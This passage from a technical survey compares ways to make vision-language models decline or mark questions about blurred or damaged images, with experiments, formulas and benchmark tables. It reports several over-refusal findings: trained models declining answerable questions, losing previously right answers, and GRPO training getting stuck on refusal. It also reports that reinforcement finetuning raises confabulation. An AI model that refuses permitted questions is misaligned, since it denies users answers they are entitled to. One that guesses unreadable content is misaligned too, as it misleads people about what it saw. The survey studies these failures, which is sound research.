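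To use these repeat runs, a developer needs token probabilities, labelled failures from similar images to train the classifier, and seven or eight times the computing. None of the four benchmarks focuses on documents.

### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding uses a damaged image to change the answer itself. The software runs the model on the original image and on a reference, such as the same image buried in noise, and favours the tokens that the original makes more likely. For each possible next token, the standard version, visual contrastive decoding, calculates:

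score = (1 + *α*) × log P(token | original) − *α* × log P(token | reference)

The number *α* sets the strength of the correction. With the blurred digit, the odds for 3 over 8 are 5 to 1 given the original image and 10 to 1 given pure noise. The method changes the odds to 5² / 10, or 2.5 to 1, at *α* = 1, and to 5⁴ / 10³, or 0.625 to 1, at *α* = 3, where the model writes 8. In effect, the method counts the evidence from the pixels more than once. This corrects a model that relies too heavily on its prior but harms one that had weighed the prior and the pixels correctly.

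Standard contrastive decoding nearly eliminates abstention. In *Lost in Contrast*, Zhang and colleagues used it with nine open models, asking each to name the dish in 2,424 photos. The models declined 3 times in 21,816 replies. One cause is a filter that discards any token less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one. In the 875 cases the researchers examined, the first token of a refusal never passed the filter without an instruction to abstain, and with the instruction it passed in about a third of those cases.

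The subtraction then removes many of the refusals that pass, because a model that may decline to answer is more likely to do so when the image is noisy, and the method subtracts whatever the noisy image makes likely. Suppose a refusal is 1.5 times as likely as the digit 3 given the original image, and 4 times as likely given the noisy one. At *α* = 1, the odds of a refusal over the digit become 1.5² / 4, or about 0.56, so the model writes the digit.

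Zhang and colleagues fixed this by giving the instruction only in a separate run on the original image:

score = log P(token | original, instruction) + *α* × [log P(token | original) − log P(token | reference)]

The contrast now comes from two runs without the instruction, so it no longer cancels the instruction's effect. If the odds of a refusal in those runs are 0.04 with the original image and 0.05 with the noisy one, the final odds are 1.5 × 0.04 / 0.05 = 1.2, and the model refuses.

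Using ordinary decoding without an instruction, Qwen3-VL-8B declined 16% of the unanswerable questions in a set of 512 from VizWiz. The new method raised this to 70%, but the score for the model's answers fell from 37.5 to 27.2 out of 100. All nine models had higher decision utility with the method, a measure that credits justified refusals as well as right answers.

Most of that gain probably comes from the instruction, because the main comparison gives one to the new method but not to ordinary decoding. When Zhang and colleagues used the same instruction for both methods on the food photos, the new method beat ordinary decoding by 0.7 to 3.6 points on four of five models and lost by 2.4 points on the fifth. Rewording the instruction changed ordinary decoding's results by up to 9.3 points. A developer should therefore work on the prompt first, especially as the new method needs three predictions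 for every token. The method also can't help a model that ignores the instruction. Gemma-3 declined at most one of the 2,424 food photos under each of four wordings.

### Reading doubt from the first token

A model may compute information about its own uncertainty that never appears in its reply. A probe tries to read this information directly. *The First to Know* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presented an early probe for images. Just before a model writes its first token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. LLaVA's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so each question produces 32,000 logits. The researchers trained a linear classifier on these logits for 20,523 VizWiz questions, each labeled as answerable or unanswerable.

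On 4,319 other VizWiz questions, the AUROC was about 0.90 for LLaVA. The first token was often an ordinary word such as "the", so the useful information was in the scores of tokens that the model didn't choose. Later tokens were less informative. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model grows more confident in an answer as it writes it. If so, the method may work less well on recent reasoning models, because their first token usually begins a long chain of reasoning.

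The probe may have learned to recognise bad photos. The researchers trained a similar classifier on CLIP, the image and text encoder whose vision half LLaVA uses, and it also did well with no language model involved. They take this as a sign of bias in the test data. This result fits the earlier finding that the photo alone often shows that a VizWiz question is unanswerable.

Zhao and colleagues also used the probe to trigger refusals. When the probe flags a question, the software writes the opening words of an apology and lets the model finish the sentence with a reason. The probe doesn't supply that reason, so the model may make it up.

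### Probing the layers in between

Yao and colleagues looked deeper into the model with latent representation probing. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma3-12B on three sets of text questions about images and one about driving videos. Training a probe takes four steps:

1. The model answers each question, and the software scores the answer against the known text.
2. The software records the model's activations while it writes the answer. These are either hidden states, the list of numbers each layer holds for a token, or the attention that the answer tokens pay to each part of the input. It averages them over the tokens of the answer.
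3. A small network learns to predict from these numbers whether the answer is right.
4. For a new question, the model answers as usual, and the system withholds the answer if the probe predicts an error.

The researchers tried three probe designs. The first uses the activations of all layers at once. The second uses only attention to the visual tokens, averaged over the image. The third is an ensemble that has a separate probe for each layer, keeps the five that do best on validation questions, and takes their majority vote.

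They compared the probes with eight other methods on abstention accuracy, the share of questions on which a method either lets a right answer through or withholds a wrong one. The table shows averages over the four datasets.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to say "I don't know" | 42.7% | 50.4% |
| Verbalized confidence | 60.4% | 45.5% |
| Token probability | 66.9% | 66.0% |
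| Agreement between five answers | 64.6% | 71.4% |
| Total attention to the image | 57.3% | 55.9% |
| Similarity between answer and image activations | 58.6% | 51.5% |
| Model retrained to add "I am sure" or "I am unsure" | 62.8% (no video) | 53.9% (no video) |
| Model retrained to judge answers | 72.2% | 66.7% |
| Probe on hidden states, all layers at once | 72.8% | 66.9% |
| Probe on attention to the image | 72.1% | 73.7% (no video) |
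| Ensemble of probes on hidden states | 75.0% | 72.7% |

Yao and colleagues report that the ensemble improves abstention accuracy by 7.6% over the best alternative, but the gain in their table is smaller. Averaged over both models, the ensemble scores 73.8% and the retrained judge 69.4%, a difference of 4.4 percentage points, or about 6%. Against the best alternative for each model, the ensemble leads by 2.8 points for Qwen and 1.3 for Gemma. The probe also takes much less computation than its closest rivals, because it needs neither retraining nor extra answers.

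On three of the four datasets, single-layer probes were most accurate in the middle layers, around layers 15 to 20 in Qwen and 20 to 30 in Gemma. On OCRBench v2, the largest and most varied dataset, later layers did about as well. The researchers suspect that the final stages of training disturb the signal near the output. This also supports reading activations instead of output probabilities, which come from the last layer.

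Probes trained on one kind of question didn't reliably work on another. An ensemble trained on charts, maps and web pages averaged 53.7% on Qwen's answers to the other three datasets, while agreement between answers reached 68.0%. When trained on OCRBench v2 instead, the ensemble averaged 66.8% on the other datasets, ahead of agreement at 63.1%. For Gemma, agreement was still slightly better, at 69.4% against 67.2%. A developer who can't train a probe on images like those in use may do better with agreement.

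A second transfer test seems more encouraging, but a probe that always abstained would also score well when the text is covered. The researchers trained probes on photos of text, then covered the text with white boxes, added noise to the images or changed the questions to ask about text that wasn't there. They also forced some replies to begin with words such as "I'm not sure". Abstention accuracy averaged 82.5%, higher than on the original photos in most cases. Covering the text makes nearly every answer wrong, so the test needs legible photos mixed in with the covered ones.

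The labels record only whether an answer was right, so the probe learns to predict errors of every kind. When it withholds an answer, the user can't tell whether the model misread clear print or nothing was legible. Training the probe doesn't require much data, though. The smallest dataset had about 970 training questions, and a developer can score the answers automatically wherever the true text is known.

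### Steering a model towards declining

If activations contain a signal of doubt, a developer can also try to strengthen it. *Dr. No* does this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a layer's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers wrote multiple-choice questions with an "Unanswerable" option and gave them to LLaVA-1.6. They looked for features that were more active when the model correctly declined to answer, and others that were more active when it answered correctly.

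The method then adds the top three "decline" features to the model's activations and subtracts the top three "answer" features while the model processes the prompt. A gate strengthens the change when the decline features are already active, which is meant to keep the model from declining answerable questions.

On UNK-VQA, steering raised the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined from 33.2% to 50.3% but lowered accuracy on answerable ones from 37.5% to 31.5%. The harmonic mean of the two, which is high only if both are, rose from 35.2 to 38.7. The best uncertainty-based method reached 37.3. A simpler form of steering without the autoencoder reached 38.2, so the autoencoder added little.

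The results on MM-UPD depended on why the question was unsolvable. When the photo came from a different question, steering raised success on pairs of solvable and unsolvable questions from 53.4% to 57.6%, the best result of any method. When the correct option was missing, steering reached 30.2%, while withholding answers with low token probabilities reached 41.3%. Instructing the model to abstain also beat steering alone on two of the three types of unsolvable question, although combining the instruction with steering did best when the answer options didn't fit the question.

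To find the features, the researchers made questions unanswerable by swapping the photo, asking about absent objects, adding false premises or removing the correct answer from the options. None of the questions they used had a blurred or illegible image. The features may therefore represent a mismatch between the question and the picture, which is absent when someone asks about the smudged total on a receipt. To use steering on unreadable text, a developer would need to find new features using examples of such text, on a model that has a sparse autoencoder.

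## Training a model to decline a question

Unlike most of the methods above, training changes a model's weights, so that the model declines without a special prompt or extra software. Training works well on questions that resemble the training examples. On such questions, one small model went from declining 13% of the unanswerable ones to 86%. The same model improved much less on other kinds of question, and most forms of training also led models to give fewer right answers.

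### Fine-tuning on written refusals

The simplest approach is supervised fine-tuning. Developers pair unanswerable questions with replies such as "I don't know" and adjust the model's weights to make those replies more likely. In R-Tuning, a 2023 method for text-only models, developers first tested the model on the training questions. They then ended each training answer with "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it had not. This method suits factual questions better than blurred images, because a model that correctly guesses an illegible total would learn to say that it is sure.

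The wording of the replies makes a large difference. *From Knowing to Abstaining* compares several versions of fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model. The test was the 300-question portion of VAD-R, in which half the questions ask about details the photo does not show.

| Replies in the training examples | Answerable questions answered | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 100.0% | 13.3% |
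| Short, such as "I cannot answer" | 98.0% | 28.0% |
| Short, after written reasoning | 81.3% | 73.3% |
| Detailed, saying what is missing | 92.0% | 63.3% |
| Detailed, after written reasoning | 88.0% | 65.3% |

The model learned little from examples with short refusals. Adding reasoning to the examples made it decline far more often, but it then also declined almost one in five answerable questions.

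Fine-tuning had a much stronger effect when Suresh and colleagues retrained three open models on 10,000 examples. They also tried DPO, ORPO and SimPO, three preference methods that train on pairs of better and worse replies to make the better ones more likely. ORPO combines this with supervised fine-tuning. The table shows how many of 900 unanswerable questions each version refused. Only the second column of results is for models instructed to decline when the image lacks evidence.

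| Model | Original | Original with instruction | Supervised fine-tuning | ORPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | 40.9% | 87.7% | 83.9% | 40.4% | 20.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | 65.4% | 90.3% | 87.3% | 31.1% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | 65.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% | 88.7% | 38.9% |

DPO barely changed one model but made another refuse nearly nine in ten questions, so its effect on one model does not reliably predict its effect on another.

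The questions probably explain part of the difference from VAD-R. About a third of the 900 questions ask for subjective or philosophical judgements, and others contain a false premise. A model can learn to recognise many of these from their wording, whereas VAD-R was filtered to remove questions whose wording gave away the label. Suresh and colleagues' test has four categories, none of which consists of blurred or illegible images.

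The researchers also steered the original models by changing their activations. They subtracted a model's average activations for questions it had answered from its average for questions it had refused, then added the difference while the model processed new questions. Refusals rose by 1.1 to 15.1 percentage points across 21 combinations of model and prompt. Steering raised refusals less than fine-tuning did, and usually less than a one-sentence instruction did.

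### Rep2Act: from an internal signal to a decision

Models are much better at judging whether a question is answerable when asked directly than when just given the question. *From Knowing to Abstaining* looks for the cause in the models' activations and presents a training method, Rep2Act, to close the gap.

The researchers recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its reply. For each layer, they averaged the activations for answerable training questions and for unanswerable ones. The difference between the two averages defines a direction, *d*. A new question with activations *h* then gets the score:

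score = (*h* − *c*) · *d* / *σ*

Here *c* is the midpoint between the two averages, and *σ* puts the scores on a standard scale. A positive score means the activations look more like those for answerable questions.

The later layers separated the two kinds of question well. In layer 31 of the 3B model (3 billion parameters), the researchers took the direction from prompts asking whether the image was sufficient. On activations from prompts of the same type, it separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 0.92. On activations from the plain questions, the AUROC was still 0.90, even though the model nearly always answered them. The 7B model reached 0.94 on the same test. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar mismatch between internal signals and replies in text-only reasoning models.

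Training the model to produce the same internal score for a plain question as for the explicit one raised the share of questions it correctly answered or declined by only 0.66 percentage points. The researchers attribute this small gain to the indirect link between the internal score and the words of a reply.

Rep2Act makes the decision part of the reply. The model first writes a decision token *b*, either A for answerable or U for unanswerable. It then writes its reasoning *r* and its final reply *a*:

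P(*b*, *r*, *a* | *I*, *q*) = P(*b* | *I*, *q*) × P(*r* | *b*, *I*, *q*) × P(*a* | *b*, *r*, *I*, *q*)

*I* is the image and *q* is the question. Everything after the decision token depends on it, so getting that token right matters most. Training adds three losses, or penalties, to the usual next-token prediction loss.

The routing loss trains a small classifier that reads the average activations of the later layers. If P_H is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, the loss is:

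L_route = −log P_H(correct label)

The loss is close to zero when the classifier gives the correct label a probability near 100%, 0.69 when the probability is 50% and 2.3 when it is 10%.

The margin loss applies to the decision token itself. Let *v*_A and *v*_U be the raw scores that the model gives to the two tokens. For an unanswerable question:

L_margin = max(0, 1 − (*v*_U − *v*_A))

The two scores swap places in the loss when the question is answerable. Suppose the total on a receipt is illegible, *v*_U is 2.3 and *v*_A is 2.0. U already has the higher score, but the loss is still 0.7. It falls to zero only when *v*_U exceeds *v*_A by at least 1, which corresponds to a probability of at least 73% for U over A.

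Even with the right token, a model could write U and then give an amount anyway. The route-contrastive loss works against this. The training software runs the correct reasoning and reply through the model twice, once after the correct decision token and once after the wrong one. It measures *N*, the average negative log probability per token, which is higher for less likely text:

*g* = ½ [*N*_r(wrong) − *N*_r(correct)] + ½ [*N*_a(wrong) − *N*_a(correct)]

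L_RC = max(0, 0.1 − *g*)

The subscripts stand for the reasoning and the reply. The loss is zero once the correct text is clearly more likely after the correct token, so that "the cents are smudged" fits better after U than after A. The full training objective is:

L = L_LM + L_route + 0.2 × L_margin + L_RC

L_LM is the ordinary next-token loss. The researchers first trained the classifier alone, then trained it together with a small set of weights added to the model.

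When the finished model receives a question, the software combines two estimates of the probability that the question is answerable, one from the classifier and one from the token scores. For the 3B model, it weights them equally. If the classifier's estimate is 30% and the estimate from the token scores is 60%, the average is 45%, and the model declines.

Action accuracy is the share of questions on which a model correctly chooses whether to answer or decline, regardless of whether its answers are right. Training raised it from 56.67% to 86.33% for the 3B model and from 59.33% to 88.67% for the 7B model. The trained 3B model declined 129 of the 150 unanswerable questions, up from 20, but it also declined 20 of the 150 answerable ones, up from none.

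Both losses that shape the reply were necessary. The 3B model's action accuracy was 73% without them and about 78% with either one alone. With only the margin loss, 11% of replies contradicted the model's own decision token, up from about 4%. With both losses, fewer than 1% did.

For the larger model, however, retraining hardly improved how well it decided when to decline. A first-token probe, the method from *The First to Know*, correctly classified 87.33% of the questions without changing the model. Rep2Act correctly classified 88.33%, a difference of three questions. The gap was wider for the smaller model, where the probe scored 80.67% and Rep2Act scored 87.33%.

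### Rewarding the model for declining

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, software scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several replies to the same question with each other.

The wrong reward can make confabulation worse. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) found that reinforcement finetuning made text-only models less likely to refuse unanswerable questions. A natural correction is to give 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. *TIAR* (2026) points out that declining then scores better on average whenever the model's chance of being right is below 50%, so a developer who needs more certainty has to set a larger penalty. *TIAR* instead varies the reward for declining according to how often the model's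 attempts at a question succeed.

GRPO training can also get stuck on refusal. Suppose it samples four replies about a receipt: three refusals, which earn 0, and one wrong amount, which earns −1. The average reward is −0.25, so the refusals are above average and become more likely. Once the model refuses all four times, every reply earns 0 and the model learns nothing from comparing them, even if it could read the total on a fifth attempt. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives this "abstention trap" and vanishing learning signals from theory, and notes that several groups have encountered them in practice. Its proposed fix resembles a method that rewards correct answers together with accurate stated confidence, which avoids making refusal a rewarded action.

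A reward can also cover the content of the refusal. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) rewarded a text-only model for declining an unanswerable question and for identifying what was missing. The resulting 3B model handled unanswerable questions about as well as much larger systems. *Clarify or Answer* (2026) trains vision-language models to ask a useful question when context is missing. If a receipt is unreadable, asking for a closer photo of the total would be more helpful than just refusing.

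There is some evidence that reinforcement learning can teach models to decline questions about images without much loss elsewhere. *Knowing What Not to Answer* reports that fine-tuning followed by GRPO substantially improved how small open models handled questions they should decline or correct, while their performance on fully answerable questions stayed largely the same. The paper's benchmark is a fairly demanding check because it pairs each item with an answerable version.

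### Scoring each step of the reasoning

*HumblePRM* compares two rewards, one for the final decision and one for each step. To build them, the researchers had AI models write 3,000 worked examples, each with an image description, a judgement of whether that description is enough to act on, and a reply. Half of the examples have a deliberate error in either the description or the judgement. One wrong description says the lettering on some baseball uniforms is too blurred to read when it is legible, which teaches the scorer to mark down false claims of blur.

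A small model learned from these examples to score each step. A second, otherwise identical model learned to score only the end result. The researchers then used each scorer to train Qwen 3.5 2B with GRPO, and repeated the experiment with Gemma 4 E4B.

| Model and reward | Clear images handled correctly | Ambiguous images declined because of ambiguity | Clear, safe images declined |
|---|---|---|---|
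| Qwen, original | 47.42% | 48.66% | 0.26% |
| Qwen, end result only | 54.67% | 48.34% | 11.7% |
| Qwen, each step | 54.08% | 61.55% | 4.84% |
| Gemma, original | 60.08% | 58.97% | 0.17% |
| Gemma, end result only | 62.58% | 55.42% | 1.25% |
| Gemma, each step | 63.17% | 63.59% | 1.76% |

For Qwen, scoring the steps produced more justified refusals and fewer needless ones than scoring the end result. The gain for Gemma was smaller, at 4.6 points over the original model.

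The last column comes from a second round of judging with different instructions. In that round, the original Qwen model declined 21.8% of the ambiguous images, the version trained on end results declined 72.5%, and the version trained on steps declined 91.1%. The version trained on steps did best in both rounds, but the claim that scoring only the end result taught Qwen nothing about declining holds in just one of them. The end-result scorer also gave credit for justified refusals, so the experiment doesn't test the accuracy-only grading that rewards guessing.

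These images are ambiguous in meaning. For example, a sharp photo might show unlabelled capsules that could be either vitamins or illegal drugs, with a question about how to store them. Some of the training images show poor captures or obscured scenes, but there is no separate result for them. GPT-5.4 helped choose the ambiguous test images and judged the replies, and no human checked either task. The researchers ran each evaluation once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

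### Whether the model gives the right reason

A model trained to refuse may learn only a new stock phrase. The clearest example is the first-token probe, which leaves the model to supply the reason for a refusal. When *From Knowing to Abstaining* tested the probe on the 3B model, action accuracy was 81.33%. But when a judge also required a correct answer or a valid explanation of what was missing, the score was 26%, below the original model's 30%. The probe usually stopped the model from answering at the right times, but the model's explanations were often wrong.

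Rep2Act trains the model to explain its decision as well as make it, and the paper reports better results on this stricter measure too. Its training examples describe the specific gap in each photo, which encourages the model to connect its refusal to the image. *HumblePRM* is similarly strict with ambiguous images, counting a refusal only if the model attributes it to the ambiguity.

Fine-tuning can also produce replies that both refuse and answer. The version of InternVL3-2B that Suresh and colleagues trained with ORPO did this in up to 33% of its replies. When it had no instruction to decline, only about half of its replies were certain to be refusals with no answer.

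After supervised fine-tuning, all 789 of the same model's refusals cited insufficient evidence or a similar fault in the question. A model trained on such explanations will write them whether or not it has found such a fault, so this result is weak evidence that it recognised the faults. A more convincing test would keep the question the same, change what prevents the model from answering it, and check whether the stated reason changes too.

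### Questions unlike the training examples

Rep2Act performs much worse outside VAD-R. Training raised the 3B model's action accuracy from 53.27% to 56.84% on TUBench and from 50.64% to 55.38% on UNK-VQA. Guessing would score about 50% on either test.

The internal signal did not transfer well to other datasets either. Rep2Act's AUROC fell from 0.93 on VAD-R to 0.57 on TUBench and 0.58 on UNK-VQA. The first-token probe's fell from 0.91 to 0.57 and 0.56. The earlier result of 0.90 is good evidence that the later layers distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions within VAD-R, but not that they contain one general signal for missing evidence. Unfamiliar subject matter can't fully explain the drop, since UNK-VQA uses ordinary photos. However, many of its questions are unclear, which is a different problem from an unclear image.

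Rep2Act did better with TUBench's own prompts, which state that a question may be unanswerable. The table shows the F1 score for detecting unanswerable questions.

| Type of image | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | After Rep2Act |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots of code | 7.0 | 42.1 |
| Photos | 69.1 | 68.6 |
| Geometry diagrams | 23.2 | 40.1 |
| Tables | 19.0 | 62.2 |
| Average | 29.6 | 53.3 |

The paper emphasises that the average is slightly above GPT-4o's 52.2, but GPT-4o is an old model, and labelling every question unanswerable would score 65.4. Training improved results on every type except photos, although photos are closest to the VAD-R training images. The original model was already fairly good at recognising unanswerable photo questions when the prompt mentioned that possibility.

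The training data may also have taught the model to decline whenever an image looks like a poor phone photo. Besides VAD-R, the researchers used 1,703 unanswerable questions from VizWiz, whose photos are often blurred or badly framed, and 1,703 answerable ones from a set of science questions. They left the decision token out of the loss for these examples, which reduces the risk, but the model still learned to write refusals for the VizWiz questions and answers for the science questions.

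*HumblePRM* gives more encouraging evidence about transfer. The gain persisted even though its training and test images came from different generators and template sets. The paper also describes an earlier method that added noise to key objects during training so that a model would state lower confidence when the pixels were damaged. Tying confidence to pixel damage is too narrow for judging ambiguous scenes, but it is close to what a receipt reader needs.

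None of these experiments trains a model on one kind of damage, such as blur, and tests it on another, such as darkness or glare. A developer can do this by leaving one kind of damage out of the training set, then running the degradation test on images with that damage. The test also needs repeating for each new model. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to admit that an image was missing, but GPT-5.2 attempted answers in the missing-image test far more often than GPT-5.1.

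### Right answers lost in training

When Rep2Act needlessly declines a question, it is mainly a hard one. The 3B model declined 13% of the answerable questions in VAD-R. Judging from the results, the 3B and 7B models each declined 5 of the 21 answerable questions about text and symbols. But on TextVQA, a set of 5,000 ordinary questions about text in photos, accuracy fell only from 79.56% to 79.25% for the 3B model and from 83.75% to 83.62% for the 7B model. The settings differed slightly, because the TextVQA runs used only the token scores, without the classifier, to decide whether to answer. Suresh and colleagues also found no clear loss in general accuracy after fine-tuning, but they didn't test answerable questions about fine detail.

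Overall accuracy can hide the loss of previously correct answers because newly corrected ones offset it. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, therefore tracked individual answers. Zhang first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B to answer multiple-choice questions from MM-UPD, then compared ways of making the fine-tuned model choose "none of the above" for unsolvable ones.

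Zhang's own method, ReFrain, leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged. A probe uses the model's first-token scores to rate each question, and the software replaces the answer with "none of the above" if the rating falls below a threshold. Zhang used 2,406 separate answerable items to set the threshold as high as possible without losing more than a chosen share of right answers. He tried limits of zero and 0.5%, or 12 answers.

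| Method | Unsolvable items correctly declined | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before adding abstention | 54.63% | – | – |
| ReFrain, limit of zero | 61.94% | 0 | 0 |
| ReFrain, limit of 0.5% | 74.05% | 8 | 0 |
| CLIP-UP EmbLoRA | 64.65% | 62 | 41 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 87.47% | 140 | 33 |
| ReFrain's probe with its default threshold | 92.16% | 298 | 0 |

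CLIP-UP EmbLoRA retrains the model and gives it a measure of how well the image and text match. It lowered accuracy on answerable items by only 0.37 percentage points, but that figure does not reflect the 62 answers it lost.

Fine-tuning on refusals harmed recently learned answers most. The initial training had corrected 57 of the model's mistakes, and the refusal training undid 34 of those corrections, but it spoiled only about 2% of the other right answers. A developer who has just taught a model to read a new form should therefore test the model on that form again after refusal training.

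Whether 140 lost answers is too many depends on how common unsolvable questions are. They made up nearly half of the test, with 5,052 unsolvable items and 5,626 answerable ones. If only 50 of 1,000 questions were unsolvable, then at the same rates fine-tuning would correctly decline about 7 more than ReFrain at its 0.5% limit, but get about 17 fewer answerable ones right. In an office with mostly legible scans, ReFrain would be the better choice unless a wrong answer did much more harm than a needless refusal.

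Zhang then froze all the models and thresholds and tested them on new science diagrams. ReFrain lost none of the right answers on 912 answerable items and, at the 0.5% limit, correctly declined 66.05% of the unsolvable ones. Fine-tuning on refusals declined 4.9 percentage points more of the unsolvable items. It lost 4 right answers and corrected 5 wrong ones, so the losses it showed in the earlier test were not inevitable. Both tests displayed "none of the above" as an option, and neither made an image hard to read, so the thresholds would need recalibrating before use on blurred receipts.

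## Training a model to mark unreadable characters

Declining to answer works when the user wants one fact, but it works badly for a page of text because most damaged pages are still largely legible. Suppose 1% of the characters in an archive are illegible and the damage falls at random. About 95% of five-character totals would be fully legible, but only about one in 23,000 pages of 1,000 characters would be. Dai (2026) proposes software that accepts or rejects a model's transcription as a whole. That can stop runaway output, but on pages like these it would have to reject nearly everything or accept guesses at the illegible characters.

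A partial answer keeps the legible characters and marks each unreadable one with a symbol such as ▯. A total of 47.▯0 shows that a purchase cost less than 50, which may be all an expenses clerk needs to know. A total of ▯7.80 could be above or below 50, so the clerk has to find the paper receipt.

Two research groups have trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to give answers like these, first by fine-tuning it on examples and then by using GRPO. One group trained it to mark characters that the image no longer shows, and the other trained it to mark words that it has probably got wrong.

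### KIE-HVQA: damage to single characters

*Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced KIE-HVQA, a ByteDance benchmark with 400 test items and 2,000 training items. (This is a different He from the TUBench author.) KIE stands for key information extraction, which means pulling fields such as a date or an ID number from a document.

The documents come from three sources. The researchers took 100 questions from OCRBench, a text-reading benchmark, and had AI models write questions about receipts from the WildReceipt collection. They also had GPT-4o generate 200 templates for identity cards and other documents, then added fictional details in Photoshop.

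They damaged and labelled the answers in three steps, which He and colleagues describe most fully in the conference version of the paper:

1. One model finds the text of the answer and another locates each character in it. GPT-4o then puts the characters in reading order.
2. Software degrades the image at those positions, for example with blur or by covering a character.
3. The researchers crop out each degraded character and ask GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B separately whether it is visible. A human expert decides when the two disagree.

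The model must include each clear character unchanged in its answer. It must also include any partly covered character that a person could still recognise, with a tag that notes the damage. It should leave a space for each character that nobody could identify. In the paper's example, the word "Beautiful" has six clear letters, a partly covered "e" and a hidden "t" and "i", so the final text should be "Beau", two spaces and "ful".

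Two nutrition labels show why He and colleagues want models to mark unreadable characters. Asked for the carbohydrate content on one, a small Qwen model wrote "54.1g" although something covered the second digit. The trained model wrote the equivalent of "5▯.1g". On the other label, GPT-4o gave the sodium content as "224mg". The trained model read the same three digits but tagged the middle one as partly covered. The researchers still count GPT-4o's reply as a failure to notice the damage.

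Cropping out single characters is a sensible way to keep context from influencing the visibility labels. But the labels may then be too strict, because people also use context, as the human readers in the ReasonText benchmark did. The two judges are also vision-language models, which tend to overlook missing evidence, and the benchmark later ranks both of them. If both wrongly label a smudge as visible, no person checks it.

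### Scores and training for KIE-HVQA

The benchmark compares a model's output with the reference in three ways. One score covers the clear characters, another the degraded ones and a third the final text. Each uses edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into the other:

similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer string

Two empty strings count as a perfect match. If the reference has a space where the model wrote the 4 in "54.1g", the edit distance is 1 and the longer string has five characters, so the similarity is 0.8. The final-text score alone therefore penalizes an invented digit only slightly, even though that digit could make the whole answer useless.

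Training begins with supervised fine-tuning on images of degraded words and worked reasoning about them. DeepSeek-R1 generated most of the reasoning, but it can't process images, so the researchers had GPT-4o describe each image for it. They then paired DeepSeek-R1's text with the original image.

In the GRPO stage, the reward is a weighted sum of the three scores:

reward = *c*₁ × degraded + *c*₂ × clear + *c*₃ × final

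The paper also gives a version that multiplies the combined score by 1 minus a penalty for miscounting, such as reporting one hidden letter in "Beautiful" when there are two.

The table gives average scores across the three sources, in percent.

| Model | Clear characters | Degraded characters | Final text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 16.64 | 32.81 | 16.95 | 22.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.77 | 33.73 | 26.17 | 26.56 |
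| GPT-4o | 22.78 | 36.13 | 31.74 | 30.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.94 | 34.64 | 33.53 | 35.03 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, supervised training | 49.65 | 57.25 | 49.72 | 52.20 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, supervised training and GRPO | 55.45 | 61.34 | 57.35 | 58.05 |

In *Seeing is Believing?*, He and colleagues report a gain of about 28 percentage points over GPT-4o in "hallucination-free accuracy", up from 22 points in the paper's first version. The lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro is 23 points. The metric's name is misleading because the score is an average similarity, not the share of answers without invented characters.

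The low scores for clear characters are a reason to distrust the comparison. GPT-4o got only 22.78% on them, yet in the paper's test of information extraction from ordinary documents it scored 163, not far below the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 182. InternVL3-78B got 6.09% on clear characters, less than half the score of the smaller 38B version. The scores probably depend on sorting characters into categories in a particular format, which only the trained model had learned to do, since poor character recognition can't explain these results.

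A smaller problem is that the published table probably contains copying errors, since two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL have identical results in every column and two sizes of InternVL3 have identical results on cards. The averages also imply that receipts carry about 60% of the weight, and the GRPO training data included other material from WildReceipt.

Comparing versions of the trained model avoids the format problem. Rewarding only clear characters gave a degraded-character score of 44.15%, and rewarding only the final text gave 54.06%. Both are below the 57.25% from supervised training alone, whereas all three rewards together raised the score to 61.34%. If the runs started from the same supervised model, training with only some of the rewards undid part of what that model had learned about damaged characters.

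The training did little harm to ordinary reading. On three groups of OCRBench tasks, the trained model scored 180, 179 and 183, compared with 181, 181 and 182 before training.

### Blur-OCR: tags around probable errors

In *Teaching VLMs to Admit Uncertainty in OCR from Lossy Visual Inputs*, Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) let the model guess but train it to put uncertainty tags around text that may be wrong. If curly brackets represent the tags, the model would write 47.{3}0 when the 3 is uncertain.

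Paper Notes' summary of the paper gives the reward formula, the comparison with other models and the ablations (experiments that remove or change one part of the method). A machine wrote the summary, so anyone building on these details should check them against the paper.

The group's benchmark, Blur-OCR, consists of pages made from books in Project Gutenberg, a free online library. Software lowers the pages' resolution and adds noise, blur, paper textures and objects that cover text. The benchmark has 107,520 training images and 2,048 test images.

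Before GRPO, the model learns to use the tags from its own mistakes:

1. The original model transcribes a degraded page.
2. Software aligns the transcript with the true text and finds the errors.
3. It puts tags around those errors, without correcting them. If the model left something out, the nearest word gets the tag.
4. The model trains on about 48,000 pairs of images and tagged transcripts. Some training pairs contain clean, correct text, so that the model doesn't simply learn to reproduce errors.

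Suppose the true total is 47.80 and the model writes 47.30. The training text becomes 47.{3}0. Tagging the correct text as 47.{8}0 would be worse because it would train the model to write an 8 it can't read and then mark it as doubtful.

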